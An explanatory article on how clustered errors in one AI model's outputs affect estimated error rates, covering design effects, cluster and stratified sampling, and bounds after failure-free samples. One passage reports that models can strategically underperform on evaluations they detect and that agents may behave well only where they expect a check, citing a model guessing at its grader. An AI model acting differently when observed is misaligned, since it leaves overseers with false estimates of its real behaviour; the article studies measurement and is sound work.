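# Clustered errors in the outputs of a single AI model and what they do to estimated error rates

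## Error rates measured from a sample

The error rate of an AI model is the share of its outputs that are wrong. Checking every output usually costs too much, so developers, auditors and buyers check a sample and use the sample's error rate as their estimate. All of a model's outputs come from the same weights (the numbers learned in training), and often from the same prompt, so errors tend to cluster on particular kinds of input. Depending on how the evaluator drew the sample, this clustering can make the estimate less precise than it looks, make it too high or too low on average, or do no harm.

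Suppose a company uses a language model to read the amount due on each supplier invoice. An auditor takes 1,000 of last month's outputs, compares each with its invoice, finds 50 wrong and reports an error rate of 5%.

That rate, written p, is always defined for a stated set of inputs, the *target population*, which here is last month's invoices. NCES's *Statistical Standards*, the survey manual of the US National Center for Education Statistics, separates the target population from the frame, which is the list the sampler draws from. The auditor's frame is the company's log of calls to the model. If the log omits calls that timed out, those outputs cannot enter the sample. The *sampling unit* is whatever the auditor draws independently at random, such as a single output or a supplier. The auditor could check 1,000 outputs drawn individually, or draw 20 suppliers and check 50 invoices from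 each, for the same total.

A second auditor with a fresh sample would probably not find exactly 50 errors. The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and its average over repeated samples of this kind. To compute it, score each output 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Such a score has variance p(1 − p). If the draws are independent, the variance of the total is the sum of the separate variances, np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n to get a share divides the variance by n², which gives

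standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

If we use the observed 5% for p, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/1,000), or about 0.69 percentage points. A *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*), so the auditor's interval runs from about 3.6% to 6.4%.

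Factories use the same arithmetic to assess defect rates. *Does the proportion of defectives meet requirements?*, a page in the engineering handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of 200 wafers, 26 of them defective, from a line that used to produce at most 10% defective wafers. The observed rate of 13% is 1.41 standard errors above 10%, less than the 1.645 the test requires to conclude that a new process has increased the defect rate.

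The derivation adds the variances of individual draws, which is valid only when the draws are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances for another. If wrong outputs tend to enter the sample together, the variance of the total also includes covariances, which the formula omits. Most statistical software assumes simple random sampling and independent errors, as NCES points out, so a standard program will report 0.69 points for the 20-supplier plan as well, without a warning.

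*The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Google's Gemini models, ran its statistical tests on 8,830 responses as though they were independent, but the responses came from 350 prompts that recurred across eight model variants and three guardrail settings. By the paper's own correction, they carry about as much information as 1,716 independent responses. Every main effect kept its direction after the correction, but the reported intervals were less than half as wide as they should have been.

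### One set of weights, many calls

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text, and the software running it usually chooses among them at random according to those probabilities, so the same input can produce a right answer on one call and a wrong one on the next. With the weights and settings fixed, each input x has a probability of failure θ(x), and the error rate p is the average of θ(x) over the target population.

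Two fresh calls on the same invoice x are independent given θ(x), the probability that the model fails on that invoice, so the chance that both fail is θ(x)². Ten calls on one invoice provide a good deal of information about θ(x) but much less about p, the average error rate across invoices.

In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review for psychologists who study language models, Lin (2027) accepts that repeated calls with the same prompt in fresh contexts may well be independent draws from the model's output distribution for that prompt. But Lin objects to analysing 1,000 completions as if they were 1,000 human participants, because the completions share parameters and training history, so the resulting intervals are too narrow.

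A simple case with numbers makes the difference visible. Say that all invoice layouts are equally common. On 10% of them the model fails 41% of the time, perhaps because the tax line sits where the total usually goes. On the other 90% it fails 1% of the time. Each layout is an *input type*, a group of inputs on which the model has a similar chance of failing. The overall error rate is

p = 0.10 × 0.41 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.05.

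Of the 50 errors in the audit, about 41 would come from the difficult tenth of layouts and about 9 from all the rest.

If we draw one invoice at random and call the model on it twice, the first call has a 5% chance of failing. If it fails, the invoice probably has a difficult layout (the odds are 41 to 9), and the chance that the second call also fails rises to 34%. That chance would have stayed at 5% if the second call had used another invoice drawn at random. For someone estimating p, calls on the same invoice are therefore strongly related, even though they are independent given θ(x).

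The binomial formula still holds when failure rates vary across inputs, as long as each of the 1,000 outputs comes from its own independently drawn invoice. Each output then has a 5% chance of being wrong, whatever mixture of rates produces that 5%, and the standard error is still 0.69 points. The formula stops being accurate when outputs that share a θ(x) or an input type are drawn together.

Repeated calls also make it unclear what to count. If the auditor collects ten answers per invoice, 5% of the answers will be wrong on average, but about 19% of the invoices will have at least one wrong answer. Either figure could appear in a report as "the error rate". Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues more generally that a harm rate depends on the scoring rule, the sampling protocol and the method of eliciting harmful outputs, as well as on the model.

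Current models are at least as uneven as the invoice example. In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) gave four of them 50 simulated banking tasks, with eight attempts per model at each task. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol earned full marks on 110 of 200 attempts at the 25 single-turn tasks, or 55%. If every attempt at every task had a 55% chance of success, the model would succeed all eight times on fewer than 1% of tasks, and fail all eight times even less often. Sol succeeded all eight times on 8 of the 25 tasks and failed all eight times on 5. These results rule out a single success rate common to all tasks. They do not prove that any task is impossible for the model, since a task with a 10% success rate would produce eight failures fairly often. Rupawalla also notes that reading the benchmark's measure of consistency as the chance that several new attempts all succeed requires assuming that attempts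 are independent given the task.

Research on repeated sampling uses the same set-up under other names. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives each problem i its own chance of success p_i, so that at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p_i)^k. It averages over problems only after calculating this probability, and the order affects the result. On any one problem, extra attempts close the gap to certain success exponentially fast, but across a whole benchmark the gap closes much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traced this difference to problems whose single-attempt success rates are close to zero.

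The practical response is to calculate results within each prompt before combining them across prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of models that misbehave broadly after narrow extra training, does this throughout because generations from one prompt share its difficulty, topic and influence on the model. For one of its measurements, treating every row as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

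Setting the sampling temperature to zero does not help. The model then always picks its most probable next token, so in principle θ(x) becomes either 0 or 1 and repeated calls give the same verdict. In Miller's example of true/false questions on which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1, this removes the variation between repeated answers but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4.

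### A fixed set of questions, or the population behind it

Evaluators often don't state the target population for a benchmark. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two quantities that a single score can stand for. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, while *generalized accuracy* is performance on all potential questions similar to them. The error rate in each case is one minus the accuracy.

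The two have different standard errors because different things vary. With the questions held fixed, the only chance element is how the model happens to answer. For the wider population, there is also the luck of which questions ended up in the benchmark. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these prediction noise and data noise. By the law of total variance they add up:

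p(1 − p) = average of θ(x)(1 − θ(x)) + variance of θ(x).

In the invoice example, this becomes 0.0475 = 0.0331 + 0.0144. Suppose the model answers 1,000 questions with the same mix of difficulty once each. The measured error rate has a standard error of 0.69 percentage points as an estimate for the wider population of questions, and 0.58 points as an estimate for those 1,000 questions alone. Collecting many more answers per question would bring the second standard error close to zero, but the first would not fall below 0.38 points because the sample would still contain only 1,000 questions.

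NIST saw the same pattern in real data. According to its summary of the report, the ordinary confidence interval around a simple average on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was valid for generalized accuracy but wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed questions but not on the larger population of questions they represent.

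The right quantity to measure depends on the decision. Wang regards a fixed set as the right target only in special cases, such as a driving test with published questions or a list of important open problems. A company needs no error bar to report that 50 of its 1,000 audited outputs were wrong, but it does need one when deciding whether to use the model on next year's invoices, because that decision depends on the error rate in a population it has not seen.

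The wider population is also partly hypothetical. Miller calls it "hypothetical, infinite, unseen", and benchmark authors generally write or select their questions instead of drawing them at random from a list. An interval for generalized accuracy accounts for chance variation in drawing these questions from a population that resembles them. It does not account for the error that arises if the model's users ask something else. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, therefore advises third-party evaluators to define in advance what the evaluation measures, keep test conditions as close to actual use as is practical, and prefer diverse test items, which make it less likely that a quirk shared by many items will affect the result.

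### Errors tied to the input, and other errors

The same 5% error rate can arise in very different ways. If dust is equally likely to land on any wafer on a production line, the error probability θ(x) is 5% for every wafer, and ten wafers from one box are as informative about the error rate as ten wafers from ten boxes. A language model would behave this way if a server fault cut off one output in twenty regardless of content.

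Clustered errors depend on the input. In one *Bank-World* task, which was to reconcile a merchant's returned payments, all four models charged the customer twice for the same fees, in 27 of 32 attempts overall. They credited amounts that already had the fees taken out and then collected the fees separately. Further attempts at that task mostly repeat the same mistake, so they are little help in estimating how often the models get other banking work wrong. But the chance of failure on such a task is the same whether or not anyone will check the output, so a random sample of inputs from the target population will, on average, produce these errors at their true rate.

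That no longer holds for an agent that behaves well where it expects a check and fails where it expects none. Its chance of failure depends on signs of observation as well as on the input, so a larger sample of recognisable tests only gives a more precise estimate of how it behaves when it expects a check. Kaur notes that models can strategically underperform on evaluations they detect, and guesses about the grader appear in models' reasoning. In a development run of *Bank-World*, a Gemini model split a $204 credit into two deposits because "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions". A single deposit would also have been valid, so the guess did no damage. Statistical corrections for clustering assume that θ(x) is the same on checked and unchecked calls, and they cannot repair the estimate when it differs.

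## How clustered errors change the variance of an estimate

Clustered errors can raise the variance (the square of the standard error) of an estimated error rate, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how the auditor draws the sample. In the invoice example, a tenth of the invoices have difficult layouts, and the model fails on 41% of those and 1% of the rest. The auditor could choose 1,000 outputs to check in three ways, all of which give the right error rate on average. Drawing invoices independently from the whole month's traffic gives a standard error of 0.69 percentage points. *Cluster sampling*, which here means drawing 50 layouts at random and checking 20 invoices with each, gives 1.79 points. *Stratified sampling*, which takes invoices from every layout in proportion to its share of the traffic, gives 0.58 points.

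### Two outputs of the same type

Assume for now that the model fails at the same rate θ on every invoice with a given layout, and write V for the variance of θ across the month's invoices. In the example,

V = 0.10 × (0.41 − 0.05)² + 0.90 × (0.01 − 0.05)² = 0.0144.

Draw a layout at random and check two different invoices that use it. Given the layout, the two outputs fail independently with probability θ each, so both fail with probability θ². The layout is itself random, so the overall chance is the average of θ². A variance equals the average of the squares minus the square of the average, which means V = (average of θ²) − p², and therefore

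chance that both outputs are wrong = p² + V.

The covariance of the two scores is this chance minus p², which leaves V. Dividing by p(1 − p), the variance of a single score, turns the covariance into a correlation:

ρ = V / [p(1 − p)] = 0.0144 / 0.0475 ≈ 0.30.

This is the *intraclass correlation*, which is also the share of the total variance in right-or-wrong scores that lies between layouts. At 0, the chance of an error is the same for every layout, and at 1, the model gets each layout either entirely right or entirely wrong. The rest of the variance, the average of θ(1 − θ), lies within layouts and equals (1 − ρ)p(1 − p).

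If failure rates also differ between invoices with the same layout, the algebra still holds with θ as the layout's average failure rate. When the model is called repeatedly on one invoice, the cluster is that invoice, and V is the variance of the failure probability across all invoices. This variance is at least as large as the variance across layouts, so errors on repeated calls correlate at least as strongly as errors on different invoices with the same layout.

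Engineers working on redundant flight software encountered the same equation in the 1980s. They hoped that a majority vote among programs written by separate teams to the same specification would almost never be wrong. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) defined θ(x) as the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x. Two programs picked at random both fail on a random input with probability p² plus the variance of θ, where p is the mean of θ. The two failures are independent only if θ is the same for practically every input, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications.

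Their illustration uses two similar coins. Under one condition each lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If one condition is chosen at random for both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25. This small gap grows quickly when failures are rare and concentrated. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, a single program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a vote among five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but with the variation in θ included, it would take seventeen programs.

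A 1986 study by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, reviewed in *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), supported the theory. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases. The versions failed simultaneously far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, but majority votes among three versions were still, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions.

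In this work the randomness comes from which program a team happens to write, while with a language model it comes from the random choice of text on each call, but the algebra is the same. Two calls on one random invoice both fail with probability 0.0025 + 0.0144 = 0.0169, nearly seven times the figure for independent failures. If the company ran every invoice through the model three times and took the majority answer (assuming that wrong answers agree), the error rate would fall from 5% to about 3.7%, compared with 0.7% if failures were independent. Software engineers can lower the chance that versions fail together by developing them with different methods, according to *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, which generalised the Eckhardt and Lee model. Repeated calls to one model don't offer that option.

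### Three ways to draw the outputs

With the covariances included, one for every ordered pair of different outputs, the general formula is

variance of the estimate = (sum of variances + sum of covariances) / n².

Under independent draws, the variances add up to np(1 − p) and every covariance is zero, even though some of the 1,000 invoices will share a layout by coincidence. That leaves the ordinary formula,

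np(1 − p) / n² = p(1 − p) / n,

however strongly errors cluster.

For cluster sampling, suppose the auditor draws k types independently, each with a probability equal to its share of the traffic, and checks m outputs of each, so that n = km. The variances still add up to np(1 − p), because each output, considered alone, is a random draw from the traffic. But each output now has m − 1 companions of the same type. That makes n(m − 1) ordered pairs within types, each with covariance ρp(1 − p). Pairs from separately drawn types have covariance zero. Hence

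[np(1 − p) + n(m − 1)ρp(1 − p)] / n² = p(1 − p)[1 + (m − 1)ρ] / n.

The derivation treats the supply of types as very large compared with the k types drawn.

Stratified sampling fixes the number of outputs from each type in advance. A type with share w of the traffic supplies wn outputs. The number of errors among them has variance wnθ(1 − θ), and the counts for different types are independent, so their variances add. Adding wnθ(1 − θ) over all types gives n times the average of θ(1 − θ), which is n(1 − ρ)p(1 − p). Dividing by n² gives

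n(1 − ρ)p(1 − p) / n² = p(1 − p)(1 − ρ) / n.

So the same ρ that increases the variance of a cluster sample reduces the variance of a stratified one. This happens because the sampling plans differ in how much the number of invoices with difficult layouts varies from sample to sample. That number averages 100 out of 1,000 under every plan. Under independent draws, its standard deviation is about 9.5. Under cluster sampling, the auditor draws about five difficult layouts out of 50, give or take two, and each contributes 20 invoices, so the standard deviation is about 42. Under stratified sampling, the number is always exactly 100.

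Each difficult invoice that replaces an easy one adds 0.4 errors on average. Variation in the mix of layouts therefore contributes a standard deviation of 3.8 errors to the independent sample, 17 to the cluster sample and none to the stratified sample. Chance variation in which invoices the model gets wrong within each layout contributes about 5.8 errors under all three plans. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the squares of these two contributions, which is 6.9 errors in 1,000 for the independent sample, 17.9 for the cluster sample and 5.8 for the stratified sample.

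*Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, a guide for users of the statistical language R, makes the same contrast in general terms. Stratification works best when outcomes are similar within groups and differ between them, but in a cluster sample, more similarity within groups increases the variance. An auditor who can recognise the difficult layouts before checking any outputs needs only two strata, rather than one for each layout, because taking 100 invoices from the difficult group and 900 from the easy group gives the same 0.58 points.

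### Design effect and effective sample size

Survey statisticians summarise these differences in one number, the *design effect*. It is the variance of an estimate under the sampling plan used, divided by its variance if the same number of outputs were drawn independently. Leslie Kish coined the term in 1965, as Kalton, Brick and Lê note in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, a chapter of a United Nations handbook on household surveys. Dividing n by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent outputs that would provide the same precision.

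| Sampling plan, n = 1,000 | Variance | Standard error | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | p(1 − p)/n | 0.69 points | 1 | 1,000 |
| Cluster: 50 layouts, 20 invoices each | p(1 − p)[1 + (m − 1)ρ]/n | 1.79 points | 6.8 | 148 |
| Stratified in proportion to traffic | p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)/n | 0.58 points | 0.70 | 1,435 |

The standard error grows with the square root of the design effect, so it is about 2.6 times as large for the cluster sample as for independent draws. With an estimate of 5%, a correct 95% interval for the cluster sample would run from about 1.5% to 8.5%. The ordinary formula would give 3.6% to 6.4%, and intervals built that way would contain the true rate in only about 55% of samples. If the auditor instead checked 50 invoices from each of 20 suppliers, and every supplier had its own layout, the design effect would rise to 15.9 and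 the standard error to 2.74 points.

Even a low correlation can substantially increase the variance when clusters are large, because the formula multiplies ρ by m − 1. Kaur applies the formula to safety benchmarks that contain many prompts written from a few templates. At a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 with ten prompts per template. With 25 prompts per template, it is 3.4, and the effective sample size is about 29% of the nominal one.

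Extra outputs from the same clusters soon stop helping. Written out, the effective sample size is km / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. Dividing top and bottom by m gives

effective sample size = k / [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

The term (1 − ρ)/m shrinks as m grows but never reaches zero, so the effective sample size stays below k/ρ however many outputs each cluster supplies. For 50 layouts the ceiling is 50/0.303, or 165. Twenty invoices per layout give an effective sample size of 148. A hundred per layout, or 5,000 checks, give 161, and 50,000 checks give just under 165. The standard error cannot drop below 1.70 points, because that much comes from chance in which 50 layouts the auditor drew. If a model always gives the same answer to a repeated prompt, ρ for repeated calls is 1 and the ceiling is the number of prompts.

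The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate rho from a design effect. Kish (1975), in *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys*, takes the design effect calculated from survey data, subtracts 1 and divides by the average cluster size minus 1. For the invoice sample this is 5.76/19, which gives 0.30. Kish writes the result as "roh" instead of "rho", as a reminder that it is an average of the correlations in different clusters. Planners need this step because a design effect depends on cluster size. The same layouts with five invoices each would have a design effect of 2.2, so an evaluator who reused the 6.8 from an earlier audit would overestimate the variance. Kalton and colleagues also advise against applying another survey's design effect without adjustment, and note that different estimates from one survey have different design effects. An auditor who also counts misread dates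 needs a separate design effect for them, since date errors may not cluster by layout.

Real logs rarely contain the same number of outputs of each type. If failure rates are unrelated to how many outputs each type contributes, the correct replacement for m is the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by n, which gives large clusters extra weight. If 10 of the 50 layouts supply 60 invoices each and the other 40 supply 10 each, the average is still 20, but the replacement for m is 40. The design effect is then 12.8, and the effective sample size falls from 148 to 78. When the plan also uses unequal weights, practitioners use a longer formula that Kish proposed on intuitive grounds. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999), in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*, derived it from a statistical model and concluded that it is conservative, meaning that it tends to overstate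 the loss of precision.

Effective sample size summarises only a variance, so an auditor with 7 errors and an effective sample size of 148 can't enter them into an exact binomial calculation as if there were 148 independent outputs. Kaur calls this a first-order heuristic and recommends the beta-binomial distribution, which gives each cluster its own failure rate. The results of the two methods differ most when there are few errors.

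### When to adjust

All of this assumes that the auditor knows which plan produced the sample. Many analysts instead adjust because they see that scores in the same group resemble each other. The usual tool is the *clustered standard error*. In the version Miller recommends for model evaluations, the analyst takes every pair of scores in the same cluster, multiplies their deviations from the overall average, and adds the products, divided by n², to the ordinary variance. This method estimates the covariances directly from the data, so the analyst doesn't need a separate figure for ρ.

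In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) argue that economists, who use the method routinely, often use it for the wrong reason. They argue that the decision to cluster should depend on how units were sampled and, in an experiment, how treatments were assigned, and that correlation within groups is not enough to justify it. One of their arguments is that almost any grouping produces some correlation, so correlation cannot explain why researchers cluster by state but not by gender. An auditor similarly has to choose whether to cluster by layout, supplier, currency or language, all of which may be related to errors.

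Suppose the company's invoices last month came in exactly 50 equally common layouts, five of them difficult, and the auditor draws 1,000 invoices independently. Each layout will appear on about 20 of them, and scores within a layout will correlate at about 0.30. Because the draws are independent, the standard error for last month's error rate is still 0.69 points. Clustering by layout would give about 1.8 points. Abadie and colleagues reject the common view that this adjustment is at worst harmless, because it can make intervals much wider than they need to be.

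A simulation in the 2017 draft by Abadie, Athey and colleagues shows how much clustered standard errors can overstate uncertainty. They created a population of 10 million units in 100 equal clusters and assigned each unit to treatment or control by a virtual coin toss. The treatment raised outcomes by 1 in half the clusters and lowered them by 1 in the other half, so its average effect was zero. They then drew 10,000 random samples, each containing 1% of the units. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true effect in 95% of the samples. Clustered standard errors were about seven times as large as the ordinary ones, and the intervals based on them contained the true effect in every sample.

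The larger, clustered standard error would have been correct if the population had contained 1,000 clusters and the researchers had first drawn 100 of them, then sampled units within those. The ordinary standard error would then have been too small. The authors write that "both standard errors are correct, but for different estimands", where an estimand is the quantity an estimate is meant to capture.

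An auditor can't tell from the sample alone which population is relevant. Suppose the auditor has 1,000 scored outputs, 20 from each of 50 layouts. If those were the only layouts in the month's traffic, the sample is stratified and the standard error is 0.58 points. If the auditor drew the 50 layouts from thousands, it is a cluster sample and the standard error is 1.79 points. The scored outputs could be identical in both cases, so the auditor has to find out from the company's log how many layouts there were.

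When the sample includes some but not all of the layouts in the traffic, the standard error needs a partial adjustment. With 200 layouts in the traffic and 50 of them in the sample, the standard error is about 1.58 points. The variance is very nearly a weighted average of the stratified variance and the cluster variance. The stratified variance has a weight of one quarter, which is the fraction of layouts sampled, and the cluster variance has a weight of three quarters. Abadie and colleagues derive the same weighting for treatment effects.

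Assignment matters when the auditor compares two versions of a system. A company might test a new prompt by sending it all invoices from some suppliers and sending the rest to the old prompt. If one prompt happens to get more of the difficult layouts, the measured difference in error rates will partly reflect those layouts, even if the auditor later samples individual invoices at random. The standard error of the difference therefore has to allow for clustering by supplier. An estimate of a single error rate involves no assignment, so only the argument about sampling applies to it.

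Analysts on the other side of the dispute work from a model of how outcomes arise. They treat each layout's failure rate as a random draw from a wider distribution, so every imagined repetition of the study has new layouts with new rates. On this view, the auditor should cluster by layout even after drawing invoices independently, and even when the sample includes all 50 current layouts. Miller's advice follows the same reasoning. An evaluator has every passage in a reading-comprehension benchmark, but Miller still adjusts for questions that share a passage because the passages represent others that could have been chosen.

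Abadie and colleagues object that this approach requires researchers to assume a particular structure for the random part of the outcome. In their own framework, all the randomness comes from the sampling and assignment procedures. Their argument is strong for social scientists whose data cover every US state, because there are no other states to sample. It is weaker for a company whose suppliers change their invoice templates and whose customers keep finding new uses for a model. That company will see new types of input, and an estimate that ignores them covers less than the company wants to know.

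### Auditing last month and forecasting the next

An audit estimates how often the model was wrong on outputs that already exist. If those outputs are last month's traffic, the set of layouts is fixed, and the only randomness is in which invoices the auditor picks. A forecast estimates how often the model will be wrong on future invoices, some of which may have layouts nobody has seen. The current layouts then serve as a sample of what suppliers produce, whether or not anyone drew them at random.

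The table gives standard errors for both questions, again for a month with 50 equally common layouts and many more invoices than the auditor checks. The calculation assumes that the variation among those layouts is typical of the wider supply.

| Quantity to estimate | 1,000 independent draws | 20 invoices from each of the 50 layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Last month's error rate | 0.69 points | 0.58 points |
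| Long-run rate over all layouts that suppliers might use | 1.83 points | 1.79 points |
| Rate in one later month with 50 entirely new layouts | 2.50 points | 2.47 points |

Stratifying by layout improves the audit noticeably but barely changes the forecast, whose uncertainty comes mainly from having seen only 50 layouts. Checking every one of last month's outputs would eliminate the audit's sampling error but still leave a standard error of 1.70 points on the long-run rate. The last row is higher because the number of difficult layouts among a single month's 50 varies by chance and could be, for example, two or eight.

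A decision can depend on whether the question is about last month's error rate or the model's long-run rate. Suppose the contract with the model's vendor sets a maximum error rate of 4%, and the stratified sample gives 5%. For last month's rate, the excess is 1.7 standard errors. This is more than the 1.645 that a one-sided test at the 5% level requires, so the company has grounds to claim a breach. For the long-run rate, the same excess is less than 0.6 standard errors, which is below that threshold.

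A forecast doesn't always need the larger figure. If next month's invoices use the same 50 layouts in the same proportions and the model is unchanged, next month's rate will equal last month's except for random variation in individual outputs, and the audit's figure of 0.58 points is enough. If new layouts from the same supply replace five of the 50, the typical gap between the stratified estimate and next month's rate rises to about 0.95 points. The company can count from its log how many layouts changed in previous months, but it can't use a single month's sample to check the assumption that new layouts will be about as difficult as the old ones.

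## What a sample with no failures shows

Suppose the company switches to a better model, and the auditor checks 300 of its outputs without finding an error. The ordinary formula now gives a standard error of √(0 × 1/300), which is zero, and an interval that runs from 0% to 0%. The clustered standard error is zero as well, because every score equals the average. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give this collapse as one reason to avoid the ordinary interval in small evaluations. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, on which that interval rests.)

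The false certainty can also end a test too early. Some simulation programs keep drawing samples until the interval is narrow enough. *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025), a review of such procedures, gives the example of an event with a true probability of 0.1% and a first batch of 30 draws. About 97% of first batches contain no event, and the program then stops and reports a rate of exactly zero.

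### The rule of three

A better method is to ask how high the true rate could be before a clean sample became implausible. If each output is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, all n outputs are right with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. For 300 outputs, any rate above 0.99% would produce a sample with no failures less than 5% of the time, so 0.99% is a 95% upper bound.

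James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this *rule of three* for doctors in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no complications in series of more than 30 patients. After 100 operations without a complication, a surgeon's complication rate could still be as high as 3%.

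The true rate may be far below the upper bound, which is not an estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using the bound out of caution can lead to mistaken predictions or decisions later. The paper recommends a Bayesian analysis with a prior based on what is already known about the rate, partly because priors meant to be neutral give different results. After 300 clean outputs, for example, a uniform prior gives a 95% bound of 0.99%, while the Jeffreys prior, another common default, gives 0.64%.

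### Ten invoices from each of 30 layouts

The rule of three assumes independent draws. Suppose that suppliers use thousands of equally common layouts, and that the new model always fails on 1% of them and reads all the others correctly. If the auditor draws 300 invoices independently, the chance of finding no errors is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. If the auditor instead draws 30 layouts and checks ten invoices with each, the chance that none of the 30 is a failing layout is 0.99^30, or 74%. Checking more than one invoice per layout adds no information, because the model gets all the invoices with a given layout right or all of them wrong.

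An auditor who applied the rule of three to all 300 outputs would report with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. The defensible bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. This bound is valid however strongly errors cluster, because the first invoice from each layout is an independent draw from the traffic, and the whole sample can be free of errors only if the outputs for those 30 invoices are.

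If the 30 sampled layouts were the only ones in last month's traffic, the sample is stratified by layout, and any layout on which the model always fails would have produced failures in it. The chance of a sample with no failures is then at most (1 − p)^300, so the 1% bound is valid for last month. The bound does not cover layouts that suppliers introduce next month.

### When a layout fails only some of the time

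Few real models are completely right or completely wrong on every layout. The *beta-binomial model* covers the cases in between. It gives each layout its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1), and treats outputs as independent once that rate is fixed. The overall rate p and the intraclass correlation ρ determine the two parameters of the curve:

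α = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and β = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ.

The chance that m outputs from one layout are all right is then

B(α, β + m)/B(α, β) = [β/(α + β)] × [(β + 1)/(α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + m − 1)/(α + β + m − 1)],

where B is the beta function. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, use this formula for the chance that repeated attempts at a problem never produce a correct answer. Exchanging right and wrong gives the chance of a clean sample.

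With p = 1% and ρ = 0.1, α is 0.09 and β is 8.91. About two thirds of layouts then have failure rates below 0.1%, and about one in forty fails more than 10% of the time. The first invoice from a layout is right with probability 99.0%. A correct reading is slight evidence that the layout is easy, so the probability rises to 99.1% for the second invoice if the first was right, and to 99.5% for the tenth if the first nine were right. All ten are right with probability 93.2%, compared with 90.4% for independent outputs. The probability of no errors in thirty such layouts, with ten invoices each, is 0.932^30, or 12%.

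| Correlation within layouts (ρ) | Chance of a clean sample if p = 1% | 95% upper bound after a clean sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 0.99% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 27% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 74% | 9.5% |

Bay and Yearick also prove that correlation always makes a run with no events more likely. For two or more outputs, (1 − θ)^m curves upward as θ increases, so its average over layouts with different failure rates is higher than its value at the average rate. When the same number of errors is concentrated in fewer layouts, more layouts have none.

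Entering the effective sample size (158 at ρ = 0.1) into the binomial formula gives a 0.99^158, or 20%, chance of a clean sample instead of 12%. The formula doesn't account for how many layouts have failure rates close to zero, which affects that chance. In this case the shortcut understates how much the audit shows, since a clean sample is about as unlikely as it would be with 210 independent outputs.

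A sample with no failures contains no information about ρ. Every score is the same, so the auditor can't compare variation between layouts with variation within them. The auditor has to take the value from an earlier audit or a similar model. Published evaluations seldom help. Kaur reviewed disclosures from nine developers, and none describes how a model's outputs depend on one another. Plant pathologists have the same problem when every leaf they sample is healthy. Madden and Hughes (1999) calculate the precision of such surveys from the number of clusters and ρ, which they can predict from how common the disease is.

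Bayesian analysts can put a prior on the degree of clustering as well as on the error rate. Bowyer and colleagues tested this on simulated evaluations with up to 100 clustered questions, and it was the only method they tried whose intervals had the right coverage at every sample size. When the sample has no failures, though, the bound on the error rate depends heavily on the prior for clustering. An auditor with no good source for ρ should report the bound based on the number of layouts.

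### How much a clean result should change a belief

Kaur treats the same problem as one of evidence, for tests that look for harmful outputs. The calculation compares two hypotheses, that the harm rate is some elevated value p or that it is half of p. A clean result on n independent prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n.

The table applies this to 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. It also shows how many clean prompts would reduce the odds by a chosen factor.

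| Higher rate (p) | Odds multiplied by, after 520 clean prompts | Prompts to halve the odds | Prompts to cut them tenfold | Prompts to cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

An AdvBench run with no harmful outputs is strong evidence against a 1% harm rate but almost no evidence against a 0.01% rate, because at 0.01% the run would probably have been clean. For rates below about 0.13%, a single harmful output among the 520 shifts the odds more than a clean run does, and at 0.01% it nearly doubles them.

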